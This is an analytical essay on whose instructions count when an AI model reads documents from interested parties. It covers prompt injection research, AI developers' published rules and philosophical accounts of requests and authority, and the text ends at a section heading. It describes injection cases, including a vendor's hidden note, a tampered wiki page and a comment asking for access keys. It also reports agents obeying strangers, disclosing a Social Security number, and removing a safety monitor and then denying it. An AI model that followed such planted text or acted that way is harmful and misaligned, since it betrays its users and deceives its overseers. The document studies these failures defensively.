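# Whose requests count when an AI processes documents written by interested parties

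## Who is speaking when a model reads a document

AI models do much of their work on text that their users did not write. A user might give a model a research paper, a contract, an inbox or a folder of code and ask for a summary, a judgement or a change. The people who wrote that material often have their own wishes about what the model does with it, and some include requests to the model in the text. The result may also affect people who wrote none of it. The problem is to decide which of these wishes should influence the model, and how much.

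Suppose a gym manager receives a draft contract from a company that sells booking software. The manager asks a model to summarise the draft and list the terms worth renegotiating. The vendor wants a quick signature, and the file includes a request that any AI system reading it treat section 9 as settled. Section 9 lets the vendor share members' records with advertisers, which the members would object to if they knew.

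If the model does what the vendor's note asks, the manager may sign something away without noticing, and the members bear the consequences. If the model ignores all of the vendor's requests, it also ignores the one to keep the price list confidential, which the manager has good reason to honour. If the model rewrites section 9 on the members' behalf and sends it back unprompted, the manager loses control of the negotiation.

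### Three roles

The manager is the *requester*, the person or organisation that gave the model its task and on whose behalf it acts. The vendor is an *author*, meaning anyone who wrote or inserted text into a document the model reads during the task. The members are *affected parties* because the task affects their interests, whether or not they wrote anything.

Requester, author and affected party are roles in a task, and one person can hold several. A gym member who emails a complaint is an author and an affected party. A programmer who runs a model on a personal project full of their own notes is all three. Models can hold these roles too. A model that assigns subtasks to other models is their requester, and it reads their reports as documents by other authors.

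A *principal* is any party whose instructions the model is meant to act on, including the requester and the company that deploys the model. The term comes from agency law, where an agent is a person who acts for another. In AI, an agent is a model that takes actions with tools, such as sending email or changing files. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out that agency in computer science involves two parties, the agent and whoever sets its objective, while agency law also covers the third party the agent deals with.

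Most tests of AI agents assume that the model serves whoever it is talking to, as Li and Shi (2026) observe in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*. In their test, a model acts for a principal while a counterparty presses it for information or concessions. Of 13 models, nine failed the principal in fewer than 20 per cent of runs. Three failed in more than half, almost always by refusing something the principal had legitimately asked for. The test is small, with 36 core situations, and its counterparties converse with the model instead of writing documents. Still, refusing broadly to guard against outsiders is not a safe default, because the model may also refuse legitimate requests from the person it works for.

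Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, gave AI agents email accounts, chat access and control of a computer, then had twenty researchers probe them for two weeks. Each agent had an owner, yet agents ran commands for people with no connection to that owner, as long as the request did not look harmful. The team argues that such agents lack a "stakeholder model", a coherent representation of whom they serve, whom they are dealing with and who else their actions affect. They tend to satisfy whoever speaks most urgently, recently or coercively. The study collected failures but does not report how often they occurred. It attributes them partly to the form in which text reaches a model.

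### One sequence of text

A language model takes in a single row of tokens (words or pieces of words), which software assembles before the model runs. For the gym manager, the software joins the deploying company's standing instructions, the manager's message and the text of the contract. *Prompt-in-Content Attacks* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how many services do this with uploaded files, often without clearly separating the parts or recording where each came from. Inside the model, every token goes through the same operation, attention, in which each position draws information from others. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) traces several failures of current models to this uniformity, since attention has no built-in way to distinguish instructions from data.

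In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, the software developer Simon Willison (2022) proposed the term *prompt injection* on 12 September, a day after Riley Goodside published examples in which GPT-3 followed an instruction inside a text instead of translating the text. He named it after SQL injection, an older attack in which text that a stranger types into a form runs as a command on the database behind it.

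Programmers can effectively protect databases against injection by sending the command and the data separately. Willison hoped for something similar in language models, but by April 2023 he thought it extremely difficult, if not impossible, on their current architecture. An *embedded instruction* is any instruction inside material the model reads, whether hostile, harmless or useful. Prompt injection is the hostile kind, meant to make the model act against its principals' wishes.

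Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, give the difficulty a mathematical form. A model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and uses one table for the whole input. The word "delete" gets the same vector in the manager's message as in the vendor's note. Later layers mix in context, so the vectors there may carry traces of the source. If trusted and untrusted text are equally likely, the smallest error with which any observer could recover the source from such a vector is

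P = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two distributions of vectors lie. It is 0 when they coincide and 1 when they never overlap. A distance of 0.98 leaves an error of 1 per cent, and only complete separation brings the error to zero.

The formula is standard statistics, so the argument depends on whether the distributions overlap. They must overlap for the initial vectors because instructions and documents share a vocabulary. Pant and colleagues assume they also overlap in the later layers, which determine what the model does. Their result therefore rules out a guarantee but gives little indication of how often a well-trained model will go wrong. It also does not cover designs that process trusted and untrusted text separately, or that let a program outside the model decide which actions to allow.

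The row does contain role labels. A chat template, the software that lays out a conversation for the model, marks where each message begins and ends and assigns it a role: *system* for the deploying company's instructions, *user* for the requester's message, *assistant* for the model's own words and often *tool* for material the model has fetched. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the result is still one flat sequence. The labels are tokens in that sequence, and the model learns how to interpret them during training.

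Role labels have some effect. In the experiments in *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), changing only the role label around a passage changed how readily models flagged an error in it. But Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that the way a text is written can matter more. They trained simple classifiers to identify, from a model's internal activity, which role it was assigning to each token. The training text was the same under every label, so the classifiers could learn only what the labels contributed. They then applied the classifiers to a conversation about gardening. The average probability that the classifiers assigned to the model's own reasoning being reasoning was 85 per cent under the correct labels, 83 per cent with no labels, and 85 per cent when every label attributed the text to the user. These figures come from one model, though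 others behaved similarly. In 1,000 trials with hostile text, the injections succeeded 2 per cent of the time where the measured role confusion was lowest and 70 per cent where it was highest.

Labels have another limitation that better training would not remove. They record the channel through which text arrived, which may reveal little about who wrote it. If the manager pastes the contract into the message box, the vendor's words carry the user label. If an assistant fetches an email thread, one tool label covers everyone who wrote in it, possibly including the requester.

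Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?*, studied the pasting case with no attacker involved. They gave 20 models 300 editing tasks in which the user pastes in some text and then types a stray remark on the next line. Every model sometimes worked the remark into the edited text, at rates from 7.7 to 66.7 per cent. In one case, a remark about a bad night's sleep ended up in a revised technical question. Adding a blank line did not help. Markers around the pasted text significantly reduced the rate in 19 of the 20 models. For Claude Opus 4.8 it fell from 19 to 2 per cent, and to zero with an explicit instruction to leave out anything outside the markers. Without markers, remarks that suited the pasted material, such as a code comment typed below code, ended up in Opus's output 56 per cent of the time. Those remarks also differed in meaning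 from the casual ones, so style may not account for the whole difference, but the result fits the finding that models judge the source of a text partly by how it sounds.

Marking the boundaries is clearly worth doing. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) is roughly right to call delimiters and role labels useful engineering practices that do not create a hard security boundary.

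### Instructions, interests and beliefs

Suppose the model knew exactly who had written each sentence. It would still need to know whose instructions to obey, whose interests to consider and whose statements to believe. People often treat these as a single question of trust, and they have different answers. (To "believe" a statement here is only to rely on it in producing an answer or taking an action.)

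*Authority* is the right to decide what the model does by instructing it. The gym manager has authority, but the vendor does not. A request from someone without authority can still have *weight*, meaning it can influence the model's decision, for instance because it comes with a good reason.

More people have interests at stake than have authority to give instructions. The members have no authority and have asked for nothing, yet a competent adviser would tell the manager how section 9 affects them. The vendor also has interests, such as keeping its prices confidential. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) explicitly separates those whose instructions count from those whose interests count, while OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes an *instruction hierarchy*, which ranks sources of instructions to determine which one prevails in a conflict.

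The vendor is probably the best source on the software's price but a poor one on whether section 9 is normal in the industry. The manager can also be wrong about section 9 and still have just as much authority over the task.

The difficult cases are those in which believing a document gives its writer authority. An email stating that the requester has already approved a payment contains, on its face, no instruction. But if the model treats the statement as true and pays, the sender has had the same effect as a principal. Shapira and colleagues accordingly distinguish the identity a person displays from authority that someone has verified.

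A model can also recognise an embedded instruction and still handle it badly. Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, gave two AI assistants an algebra quiz with five printed problems and a sixth that existed only in the file's machine-readable text. The sixth was a *hidden instruction*, one that software reads but people do not see. Both assistants solved it, though they did not follow other hidden requests, including one to identify themselves. One wrote on its answer sheet that it treated embedded notes to AI systems as content, not instructions. Howard ran each version only once per assistant, so the result is only an illustration. Arguably, the assistants were just being thorough, since the request was for a complete answer sheet, but the file's author, not the requester, had decided what a complete sheet should include.

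### Four kinds of document

These questions are much harder to separate in some documents than in others. In each of the following tasks, an author might make a request that looks legitimate or one that does not.

| Task | Requester | Authors | Others affected | Looks legitimate | Does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess a paper under review | Reviewer or editor | The researchers who wrote it | Competing researchers, later readers | Check the full proof in the appendix | Recommend acceptance whatever the paper's faults |
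| Review a counterparty's draft contract | The party deciding whether to sign | The other side and its lawyers | Customers, employees | Return comments as marked changes | Leave a clause out of the summary |
| Handle an email thread | The account's owner | Everyone who wrote in the thread | People the thread mentions | Reply by Thursday and copy in a colleague | Send the owner's private files to an outsider |
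| Change code in a repository | The developer who wants the change | Maintainers and other contributors, through comments and the README, the project's introductory file | People who use the software | Run the tests before finishing | Send the developer's access keys to an outside server |

When a model reviews a paper, it is judging the author's work. The author can help the reviewer by pointing to the appendix, but dictating the recommendation takes over the reviewer's job.

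The contract has the most obvious conflict of interest, and the law already sets duties for anyone who negotiates on another's behalf. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) turns five of them into checks on an AI agent: loyalty, keeping within the authority granted, confidentiality, candour and diligence. Candour forbids the agent from making false factual claims to the other side on the requester's behalf, even out of loyalty.

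A harmful request in an email may look routine. One agent that Shapira and colleagues studied refused a direct request for a Social Security number, then disclosed the number when someone asked it to forward the whole thread.

For all four, ignoring every instruction found in a document would block the requests in the last column, but it would also discard those in the column before it. In a code repository, that would defeat much of the purpose of the material. AGENTS.md is an open format, used by more than 60,000 projects, for files that tell coding agents how to work on a project. Kearns (2026), in *Writing an effective AGENTS.md*, lists typical contents: where the relevant code lives, which commands to run, which files need special handling and what must be true before a change is complete. *Agent READMEs* (2025), a study of 2,303 such files from 1,925 repositories, found that developers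 keep revising them much as they revise configuration.

The AGENTS.md documentation includes a sample instruction for the agent to add or update tests "even if nobody asked". This resembles Howard's sixth problem in that an author expands the task beyond what the requester said. The difference is *delegation*, a principal's stated or implied grant of limited authority to a document or its author. A developer who sets an agent to work on a project usually wants it to follow the project's conventions, and can read them in the file. Under the format's rules, the developer can also override the file with an explicit request.

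Instructions can carry a developer's delegated authority and still be bad. *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation* (2026) cites an earlier experiment by Gloaguen and colleagues in which coding agents followed files such as AGENTS.md closely, explored more of the repository and ran more tests. The files generally lowered the agents' success rate and raised the cost of running them by more than 20 per cent. Delegation also doesn't cover everything an author might put in such a file. A developer who uses AGENTS.md has implicitly accepted a line about running the tests, but not one about sending access keys to an outside server.

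## What AI developers' published rules say

OpenAI publishes the Model Spec and Anthropic publishes a constitution. Both are long documents describing how the company wants its models to behave, including when a model finds instructions in the material it reads. Each company trains its models to follow its document, so these texts are good evidence of what the developers want, but much weaker evidence of what the models do. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) acknowledged that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that the company made the same admission in October 2026, a week after it disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. OpenAI also measures compliance with an automated grader that scores responses from 1 to 7.

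The Model Spec changes often. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record revisions in September, October and December 2025 and in August 2026, and a larger rewrite followed on 29 October 2026. The October 2025 revision matters most for documents because it clarified that a model may sometimes treat relevant tool output as having implicit authority, provided this matches what the user wants and avoids unintended side effects. The 2026 rewrite organises the text around five values, but the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with the earlier text and found the hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged". The October 2025 wording may still have changed in places.

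The rewrite treats outsiders as a more prominent source of danger. In the 2025 list of risks, a third party misleading the model was one example of how a model might come to pursue the wrong goal. Mowshowitz reports that third-party manipulation is now a separate category, alongside failures by the model itself and harmful instructions from users or developers.

### OpenAI's chain of command

OpenAI calls its instruction hierarchy the chain of command. It has five levels of authority and a sixth category for text that has none:

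1. *Root*: rules in the Model Spec that no message can override.
2. *System*: rules that OpenAI sets and can vary, for example between products or age groups.
3. *Developer*: instructions from whoever builds an application on the model.
4. *User*: instructions from the person using it.
5. *Guideline*: defaults that a user or developer can override without saying so, through context alone.
6. *No authority*: tool outputs, quoted or untrusted text in any message, and the model's own earlier messages.

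The gym manager is a user. If a software firm built the contract-review tool the manager is using, that firm is the developer, and its instructions take priority over the manager's when they conflict.

To apply the chain of command, the model first collects candidate instructions from the Model Spec itself and from unquoted plain text in system, developer and user messages. It gives each candidate the authority of the section or message that contains it. Then it discards the candidates that do not apply and follows the rest.

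A candidate instruction may be set aside because it conflicts with the wording or evident intent of a higher-ranking instruction, because a later message at the same level has replaced it, or because it looks like a mistake, as when a user has probably left out a "not". In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer has set the model up as a maths tutor that gives only hints, and a pupil tells it to ignore its instructions and solve the problem. The pupil's message is a candidate instruction with user authority, but it conflicts with the developer's higher-ranking instruction, so the model keeps giving hints.

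The vendor's note about section 9 arrived in an attachment, so the model excludes it before ranking any instructions. If the model gave the note the lowest rank instead, it would still follow the note wherever nobody more senior had addressed the point. The manager never mentioned section 9, so the note would prevail.

The first Model Spec, from 2024, was less clear about this. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec* summarised its order as platform, developer, user and then tool, which makes tools appear to have some authority, though the least of the four. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* puts untrusted text last in its summary of the early 2025 edition. The October 2025 list explicitly gives such text no authority. But OpenAI already told models in 2024 to treat instructions in quoted text and tool outputs as information, so the intended behaviour has probably changed less than the labels.

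OpenAI also says that lower-ranking content should not affect how the model interprets higher-ranking principles, whether that content is a command, a moral appeal or a logical argument. The vendor can still supply facts about section 9 for the model to use in its summary, but the vendor's arguments should not change how the model interprets the rule on attachments.

### How a document acquires authority

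Under OpenAI's rules, attachments, images, tool outputs and text in quotation marks or a data format such as JSON have no authority by default. Models are told to treat any instructions in them as information. For example, a model helping a manager may read a vendor's note, reason about it and mention it to the manager, but it has no duty to obey it. OpenAI also urges developers to mark untrusted text.

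Users often paste text without marking it. The model should then work out where the pasted text begins and ends, and treat it as if it were in quotation marks. In OpenAI's example, a user pastes an article on productivity and asks for an email summarising it for colleagues. The last line of the pasted text is an instruction to search the user's inbox for sensitive data and forward it. The model should draft the email, point out that line and ask whether the user meant it. In tests by Panthi and colleagues, every model sometimes confused a user's remark with the text pasted above it.

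A user who asks the model to follow the steps on a particular page openly delegates authority to that page. OpenAI also recognises implied delegation, and its example comes from coding. When a user asks a coding assistant to implement a feature, the assistant should act in line with AGENTS and README files and with relevant code comments, even though the user has mentioned none of them. Because the same files can contain irrelevant or malicious instructions, OpenAI gives the model four possible responses:

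- Ignore an instruction that is clearly unrelated to the task.
- Follow an instruction that the user clearly intends and that carries little risk.
- Ask the user about an instruction that they might intend but that could have serious side effects.
- Otherwise, act on a best guess and state the assumption and the uncertainty prominently in the final answer.

Whether the model should follow an instruction it finds in a tool's output depends on whether the user would want it to and on how much damage a wrong guess could do. To judge what the user would want, the model considers which tool call produced the text, how trustworthy the source is, and how much the user probably knows about the text and controls it. An AGENTS.md file in the current directory is likely to be more trustworthy than a stray text file in a downloads folder, and the model should not trust a random web page at all. The model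 also considers how well the instruction fits the user's own request and how much freedom the user has given it. The potential damage depends partly on the setting, since a command can do more harm on the user's own computer than in a disposable test environment.

A file can be in the user's current directory without the user knowing what it says. For example, a developer who has just downloaded someone else's repository may never have opened its AGENTS.md. In that case, OpenAI's criterion of knowledge and control calls for more caution than its example suggests.

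OpenAI also requires an agreed *scope of autonomy*, which covers what the model may do, what it may spend and when it must stop to ask. Only the original user or developer can widen this scope, and the model must stay within it even when going further seems to be in the user's interest. A document's author therefore cannot enlarge the task. This is in tension with the sample line in the AGENTS.md documentation about adding tests "even if nobody asked". If the developer's request already included the project's conventions, as is probably the case in most repositories, the tests are within scope. Otherwise, the agent should ask.

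The 2026 edition may have weakened one of these protections, the duty to control side effects. It was a root rule in October 2025, but Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI has since moved it to the user level, where a user can explicitly override it. He regrets the change, though he adds that, according to Claude Opus, it makes no functional difference given what users could already do. The change could matter when a user has told an agent to stop asking for confirmation, because OpenAI prescribes asking as the response to the riskier embedded instructions.

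### OpenAI's examples

OpenAI illustrates partial delegation with a developer who runs a customer service assistant for a shop called Acme and tells it not to offer free shipping. The developer also passes on a customer's communication preferences in quotation marks. The assistant may adapt its style to them but must ignore anything that would affect the substance of what it does. The preferences include requests to end every reply by thanking the customer for shopping at Acme and to grant any shipping discount the customer asks for. When the customer then asks for free shipping, the correct response is to refuse and end with the thank-you.

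The customer has now asked for free shipping twice, once in quoted text and once in their own message. The quoted request has no authority because the developer delegated only style. The request in the message has user authority, but the developer's instruction outranks it. OpenAI marks two replies as violations. One grants free shipping, and the other refuses it but omits the thank-you, ignoring a request that the developer had allowed.

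In the spam example, a developer asks the model to answer only yes or no on whether a blog comment is likely to be spam. The comment promotes a cryptocurrency and includes a line assuring language models that it is relevant. The model should answer yes, because the developer asked for its judgement of the comment and did not let the commenter decide the answer. An author who asks an AI reviewer to recommend a paper is also trying to decide a judgement that someone else requested. The added line could itself count as evidence of spam, since people with something relevant to say have little reason to address the filter. The example does not settle whether it should, because the comment would be spam without that line.

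In the wiki example, a user explicitly delegates to a document by asking the model to follow the instructions on a page of the company's internal wiki to set up new security procedures. An intruder has altered the page, so that among ordinary policy updates it tells readers to switch off two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrative access. The model should report that these directives contradict normal security practice, suggest that someone may have compromised the page, and ask for confirmation before changing anything. The user trusted the page as they believed it to be, so the model should notice when someone has probably changed it.

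An instruction can also be dangerous even when it is relevant and seems helpful. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user asks about a tax credit and gives their income and Social Security number. The model finds a web page that recommends checking eligibility through a link containing both. Just opening the link could expose the number to a stranger, so the model should keep looking for an official source.

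KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes an example from the new edition in which an agent that pays invoices automatically receives one with changed bank details. The agent should ask before it pays. The user has authorised payment in general, so whoever writes the invoice can control where the money goes by stating an account number, without giving the agent any instruction. OpenAI partly addresses this problem by having the model check a claim when acting on it would be costly, even if the claim comes from a source the model normally relies on.

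### Anthropic's constitution

Under Anthropic's constitution, its model Claude takes instructions from three kinds of principal: Anthropic itself, operators (the companies and individuals who build products on Claude) and users. Principals are defined by their role, so another AI model that assigns Claude a subtask can be its user.

Everyone and everything else is a non-principal. This includes AI agents working for someone else and people in the conversation whom Claude does not represent, such as the other party when Claude translates for a user. Documents, search results and tool results form a further group, which Anthropic calls conversational inputs. They keep that status whether a user supplies them or Claude finds them, so the manager does not turn a contract into an instruction by uploading it.

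Anthropic tells Claude to treat instructions from all these sources as information. In its example, a user shares an email containing instructions, which Claude should not follow directly but should take into account when deciding how to act on its principals' guidance. Suppose the sender asks for a reply by Thursday. If the user wants help managing their inbox, Claude might draft a reply and mention the deadline. If the user wants the email translated, Claude should translate the deadline along with everything else, without acting on it.

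Anthropic suggests that Claude can reasonably trust the output of a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, but should be sceptical of unreliable websites. Its constitution also says that if an AI agent passes on an approval it has no authority to give, Claude should treat the message as a report that someone approved the request. This rule is useful when an email states that the requester has agreed to a payment, because Claude can note the report and still check with the requester.

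In a negotiation, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing its interests. If Claude were negotiating for the gym manager, it could press for a lower price and keep the manager's upper limit private. It could not invent a rival offer, but it would not have to point out that the vendor had set its price too low.

Constantin notes that Microsoft published its own rulebook in September 2026. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept shutdown, and it must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training but planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. These provisions would help when a document describes a way around a restriction,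 because the agent should stop rather than use it. They would help less with the contract, because the vendor and the manager are both human and the model has to know which of them is in control.

### The contract and the repository under both documents

OpenAI addresses the AGENTS.md case directly. The other entries in this table apply each company's general rules to the gym manager's contract and a developer's repository.

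| Situation | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor's note asks AI systems to treat section 9 as settled | No authority, so the model reviews section 9 normally | Information, so Claude reviews section 9 normally |
| The vendor asks for its price list to stay confidential | No authority, but it may help the model interpret what the manager wants | Information, plus some consideration for the vendor |
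| Section 9 would harm the gym's members | Tell the manager, take no independent action | Tell the manager, take no independent action |
| AGENTS.md asks agents to run the tests | Follow it, by implied delegation | Follow it if the developer would want that |
| A README asks agents to install an unfamiliar package | Ask first if the side effects could be serious | Use judgement about the risk and the developer's wishes |
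| A code comment asks for access keys to go to an outside server | Do not send them | Do not send them |

The OpenAI and Anthropic documents lead to the same results in clear cases, but for different reasons. Under OpenAI's, a principal can give a README some authority. Under Anthropic's, the README is always information, and the agent follows it because it is good evidence of what the developer wants. This difference has no effect when the README contains an instruction to run the tests. It could matter when a file contains an instruction that its readers would normally follow but that this particular developer seems likely to dislike. An agent that treats the file as having delegated authority may comply until the developer objects, while one that treats it as evidence has a reason to check.

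Both companies would want the model to protect the members by informing the manager. OpenAI compares the model to a conscientious employee, who may push back when a request runs against the user's interests but respects the user's final decision. It forbids the model to act as an enforcer of morality, or to contact people on its own initiative to resolve a user's problem. OpenAI has said that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one its models should pursue autonomously. Anthropic likewise wants Claude to prefer raising concerns or declining to help over taking drastic action on its own.

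The newest edition of OpenAI's Model Spec improves the members' position somewhat. One of its five values is care, which, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI also lost something, because it removed a section telling the model to love humanity and described the deletions as retiring style guidance. For the members, the new value is arguably more useful than the deleted section, because it directs attention to the people a particular task affects.

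Neither company's passages on outside content set a general rule that the model must tell the requester about an embedded instruction. In OpenAI's examples, the model reports the stray line in the pasted article and the suspicious directives on the wiki, but when a web page contains a request for language models to add a link to their answers, the model leaves the link out without mentioning it. Silence is reasonable for a web page that the user will never think about again, but it would be a poor choice for the contract. The note shows the manager which clause the vendor does not want to discuss, and that may be the most useful information in the file.

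The rules are also vague about how much weight a legitimate request from an outsider should have. Suppose the manager asks the model to send the vendor's prices to a competitor to get a better quote. OpenAI tells the model to consider the plausible preferences of third parties when it interprets instructions, but the manager's instruction is already clear. Anthropic asks the model to be considerate towards the vendor but doesn't say how far to go. Unless a law or an existing agreement protects the prices, neither document clearly supports doing more than reminding the manager that the vendor asked for confidentiality.

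Many people can write in a repository, and their instructions may conflict. One person might write in AGENTS.md that agents should leave a folder alone, while another later adds a comment inside the folder asking agents to update it. Both may have the developer's implied permission to instruct agents. OpenAI's rule that later messages replace earlier ones applies to messages at the same level of authority, but it is unclear whether it extends to files. The model would have to infer which instruction the developer would prefer, or ask.

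### Criticisms and replies

Mowshowitz's main new criticism of the 2026 edition is that many of the added examples have overdetermined answers. Several considerations support the same answer, so the examples don't show a model or a human reader which should take priority when they conflict. The 2025 examples about documents have the same weakness. The spam comment would obviously be spam even without its added line, and the directives on the wiki would alarm anyone who knows a little about security.

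This matters most where OpenAI tells the model to rely on "context, common sense, and careful judgment". Suppose the wiki page told staff to move their passwords to a new password manager that the model did not recognise. An IT department might well write that, but so might an intruder, and the model could not use common sense to tell which of them had written it.

The model can still use OpenAI's four responses, because they do not require it to know who wrote the directive. The user might intend the directive and it could cause serious harm, so the model should ask. However, OpenAI warns that users who must confirm trivial actions may start approving everything out of habit. Some jobs also do not allow questions. The spam filter can answer only yes or no, so it can neither ask nor flag an assumption, and a model that sorts thousands of submissions overnight has nobody to consult. The objection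 that common sense leaves the hard cases undecided is therefore strongest for unattended work, where a person is also least likely to see an author's request.

A broader defence is that no set of instructions can cover every situation. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models need to understand human intentions and values so that they can exercise good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The 2025 edition describes its specific rules as templates for balancing goals whose relative importance is hard to put into words. These are good reasons to rely on judgement, but they are also reasons to include harder examples, because a template is most useful near the boundary between two answers.

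Anthropic relies more heavily on judgement. In its constitution, it accepts that rules are more predictable, make violations easier to identify and make a model harder to manipulate. It still prefers judgement in most cases, arguing that rules do not cover every situation and can produce bad results when a model applies them rigidly. Mowshowitz, an outside commentator, draws the same contrast, describing OpenAI's text as principles and rules of action and Anthropic's as an emphasis on character and virtue.

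The concession about manipulation matters more when interested parties write the documents, because some of them write to influence the model. But the two companies' approaches are closer here than the contrast implies. Both start from a firm rule that instructions in a document do not bind the model, and both then rely on the model's judgement about what the requester would want done with the document. An author can therefore still try to convince the model that the requester would approve of what the author wants.

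In a passage of its new edition that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI tells the model not to treat its prediction of what a user might eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. Implied delegation comes close to doing that. A coding assistant follows the README because it predicts that the developer would want it to, though the developer may never have considered the question. Implied delegation is compatible with OpenAI's principle as long as the model acts on such predictions only when the stakes are low or the developer can easily see and reverse the result. The October 2025 wording mostly keeps to that limit, because it reserves unquestioning compliance for low-risk instructions and requires the model to announce its guesses.

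## When a request from an outsider is a reason to act

OpenAI and Anthropic both deny authority to whoever wrote a document, but neither settles how much an author's legitimate request should count. Philosophers have studied the more general question of how one person can give another a reason to act simply by asking. Lawyers face a practical version of it, since they receive requests from people who are not their clients.

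### Three ways to give someone a reason

The philosopher David Enoch, in *Reason-Giving and the Law*, distinguishes three ways people give each other reasons. In *purely epistemic* reason-giving, one person points out a reason that already existed. Enoch imagines planning to tell a colleague exactly what he thinks of him, until someone mentions how the scene would affect the department. In *triggering*, a person changes the facts so that a general reason now applies to a particular case. A grocer who raises the price of milk gives customers a reason to buy less of it, because they already had a reason to save money. In *robust* reason-giving, the reason seems to come from the request itself. When Enoch asks a colleague to read his mediocre draft on a topic that does not interest her, she gains a reason to read it.

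The gym manager's vendor can do all three in one document. The vendor might point out in a comment that paying quarterly avoids a bank charge. Saying that the quoted price lapses on Friday gives the manager a reason to act by then, because the manager already wants a low price. When the vendor asks the manager to keep the price list confidential, the request itself is meant to be the reason.

Enoch defines an attempt at robust reason-giving by the asker's intentions:

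- The asker intends to give the other person a reason, and communicates that intention.
- The asker intends the other person to recognise the intention.
- The asker intends the reason to depend, in an appropriate way, on that recognition.

Suppose the colleague reads the draft only because the head of department overheard the request and would disapprove of a refusal. Enoch gets what he asked for, but his request doesn't work in the way he intended.

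An attempt can have all three features and still produce no reason. Before Enoch asked his colleague to read the draft, it was already true that she would have a reason to read it if he asked. Something must explain why this was true of his request and perhaps not of a stranger's. One possible explanation is that being asked is part of what it is to have a reason, much as some people hold that having an obligation just is being under God's command. Enoch finds this implausible for requests between ordinary people. He concludes that his colleague already had a standing reason to do what he asks, within limits, and that the request triggered it. Requests are therefore a special case of triggering, distinguished by the asker's intentions.

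If Enoch is right, the vendor's request for confidentiality is only as strong as the existing reasons to do what the vendor asks, which might include a working relationship worth keeping, ordinary courtesy or a legal duty. The note about section 9 has no such support, because the manager has no existing reason to let the other side choose which clauses to examine.

Enoch writes about reasons that justify an action, which he distinguishes from whatever motivates people to act. His account can therefore be applied to AI, because we can ask whether the vendor's request justifies leaving the prices out of a summary without deciding whether a model has motives.

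Not everyone agrees that a request creates a new reason to act. Weltman, in *What Makes Requests Normative?*, argues that a request only reveals relevant information. *How Requests Create Reasons* holds that requests make existing duties specific, as when a general duty to help people becomes a reason to help this person now. *The Discretionary Normativity of Requests* accepts that requests create new reasons but calls them discretionary in some sense.

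All of these accounts can explain why the vendor's confidentiality request deserves some weight. Weltman's fits the developers' rules most easily, since both companies tell their models to treat embedded instructions as information. The accounts differ more when the model already knows what the author wants. If the vendor obviously wants confidentiality, an explicit request still adds a reason on Enoch's account but adds little on Weltman's.

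### Authority displaces other reasons

A person who receives a request still decides whether to do what was asked. Owens, in *What Is the Problem with Authority?*, quotes Joseph Raz's view that authority moves the decision from one person to another. Raz thinks a legitimate directive combines a reason to do as directed with an *exclusionary* reason, which is a reason not to act on certain considerations against doing so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) gives the example of a workplace manager whose instruction may displace an employee's view that another task would be more efficient, but may leave in place the objection that the assigned task is dangerous or immoral.

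Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's in this way. His answer is the *service conception*, on which authority exists to help people act on reasons they already have. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, sets out its three main conditions:

- *Normal justification*: people would conform better to the reasons that already apply to them by following the directives than by relying on their own assessment.
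- *Dependence*: whoever issues the directives bases them on those same reasons.
- *Independence*: on the matter in question, it is more important to act well than to decide for oneself.

The vendor's note fails the normal justification condition, since a manager who let the vendor decide what to examine would probably end up with a worse contract. It also fails dependence, because the vendor wrote it to serve its own interests. A coding agent has more reason to follow an AGENTS.md file. Maintainers usually know how to build and test their own project, so the agent may do better by following their instructions than by guessing. But Gloaguen and colleagues found that such files generally lowered agents' success rates, so this benefit can't be assumed.

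Knowing more than the reader may not be enough to give someone authority either. Stephen Darwall offers the counterexample of a financial adviser whose instructions would improve a client's investments. A client who ignores them may be foolish, but does not have to answer to the adviser. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Raz could reply that the adviser is only making recommendations, or that clients may have good reason to make such choices themselves. On either view, a model should take the vendor's expert advice on installing the software seriously, but the manager can still choose to install it differently.

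Something like the independence condition also applies when a person asks for a judgement. If a scientific paper's reviewer passes on the author's own verdict, the editor has no check on the author. This is true even though the author may understand the paper's weaknesses better than any reviewer, and a scrupulous author might even predict the right verdict more often.

In 2006 Raz added that "the legitimacy of an authority must be knowable to its subjects". A model often cannot tell who wrote a sentence, let alone whether that person's directives would help the requester. On this version of the theory, text of unknown origin has no authority, which supports the developers' default. But Kirby finds that other parts of Raz's work point the opposite way. Placani, in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, objects that meeting the normal justification condition only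 gives people reason to believe that they may act *as if* someone had authority. That may be enough for a coding agent, since the developer wants the agent to follow the project's conventions and need not care whether whoever wrote them has authority in Raz's full sense.

### What agency law adds

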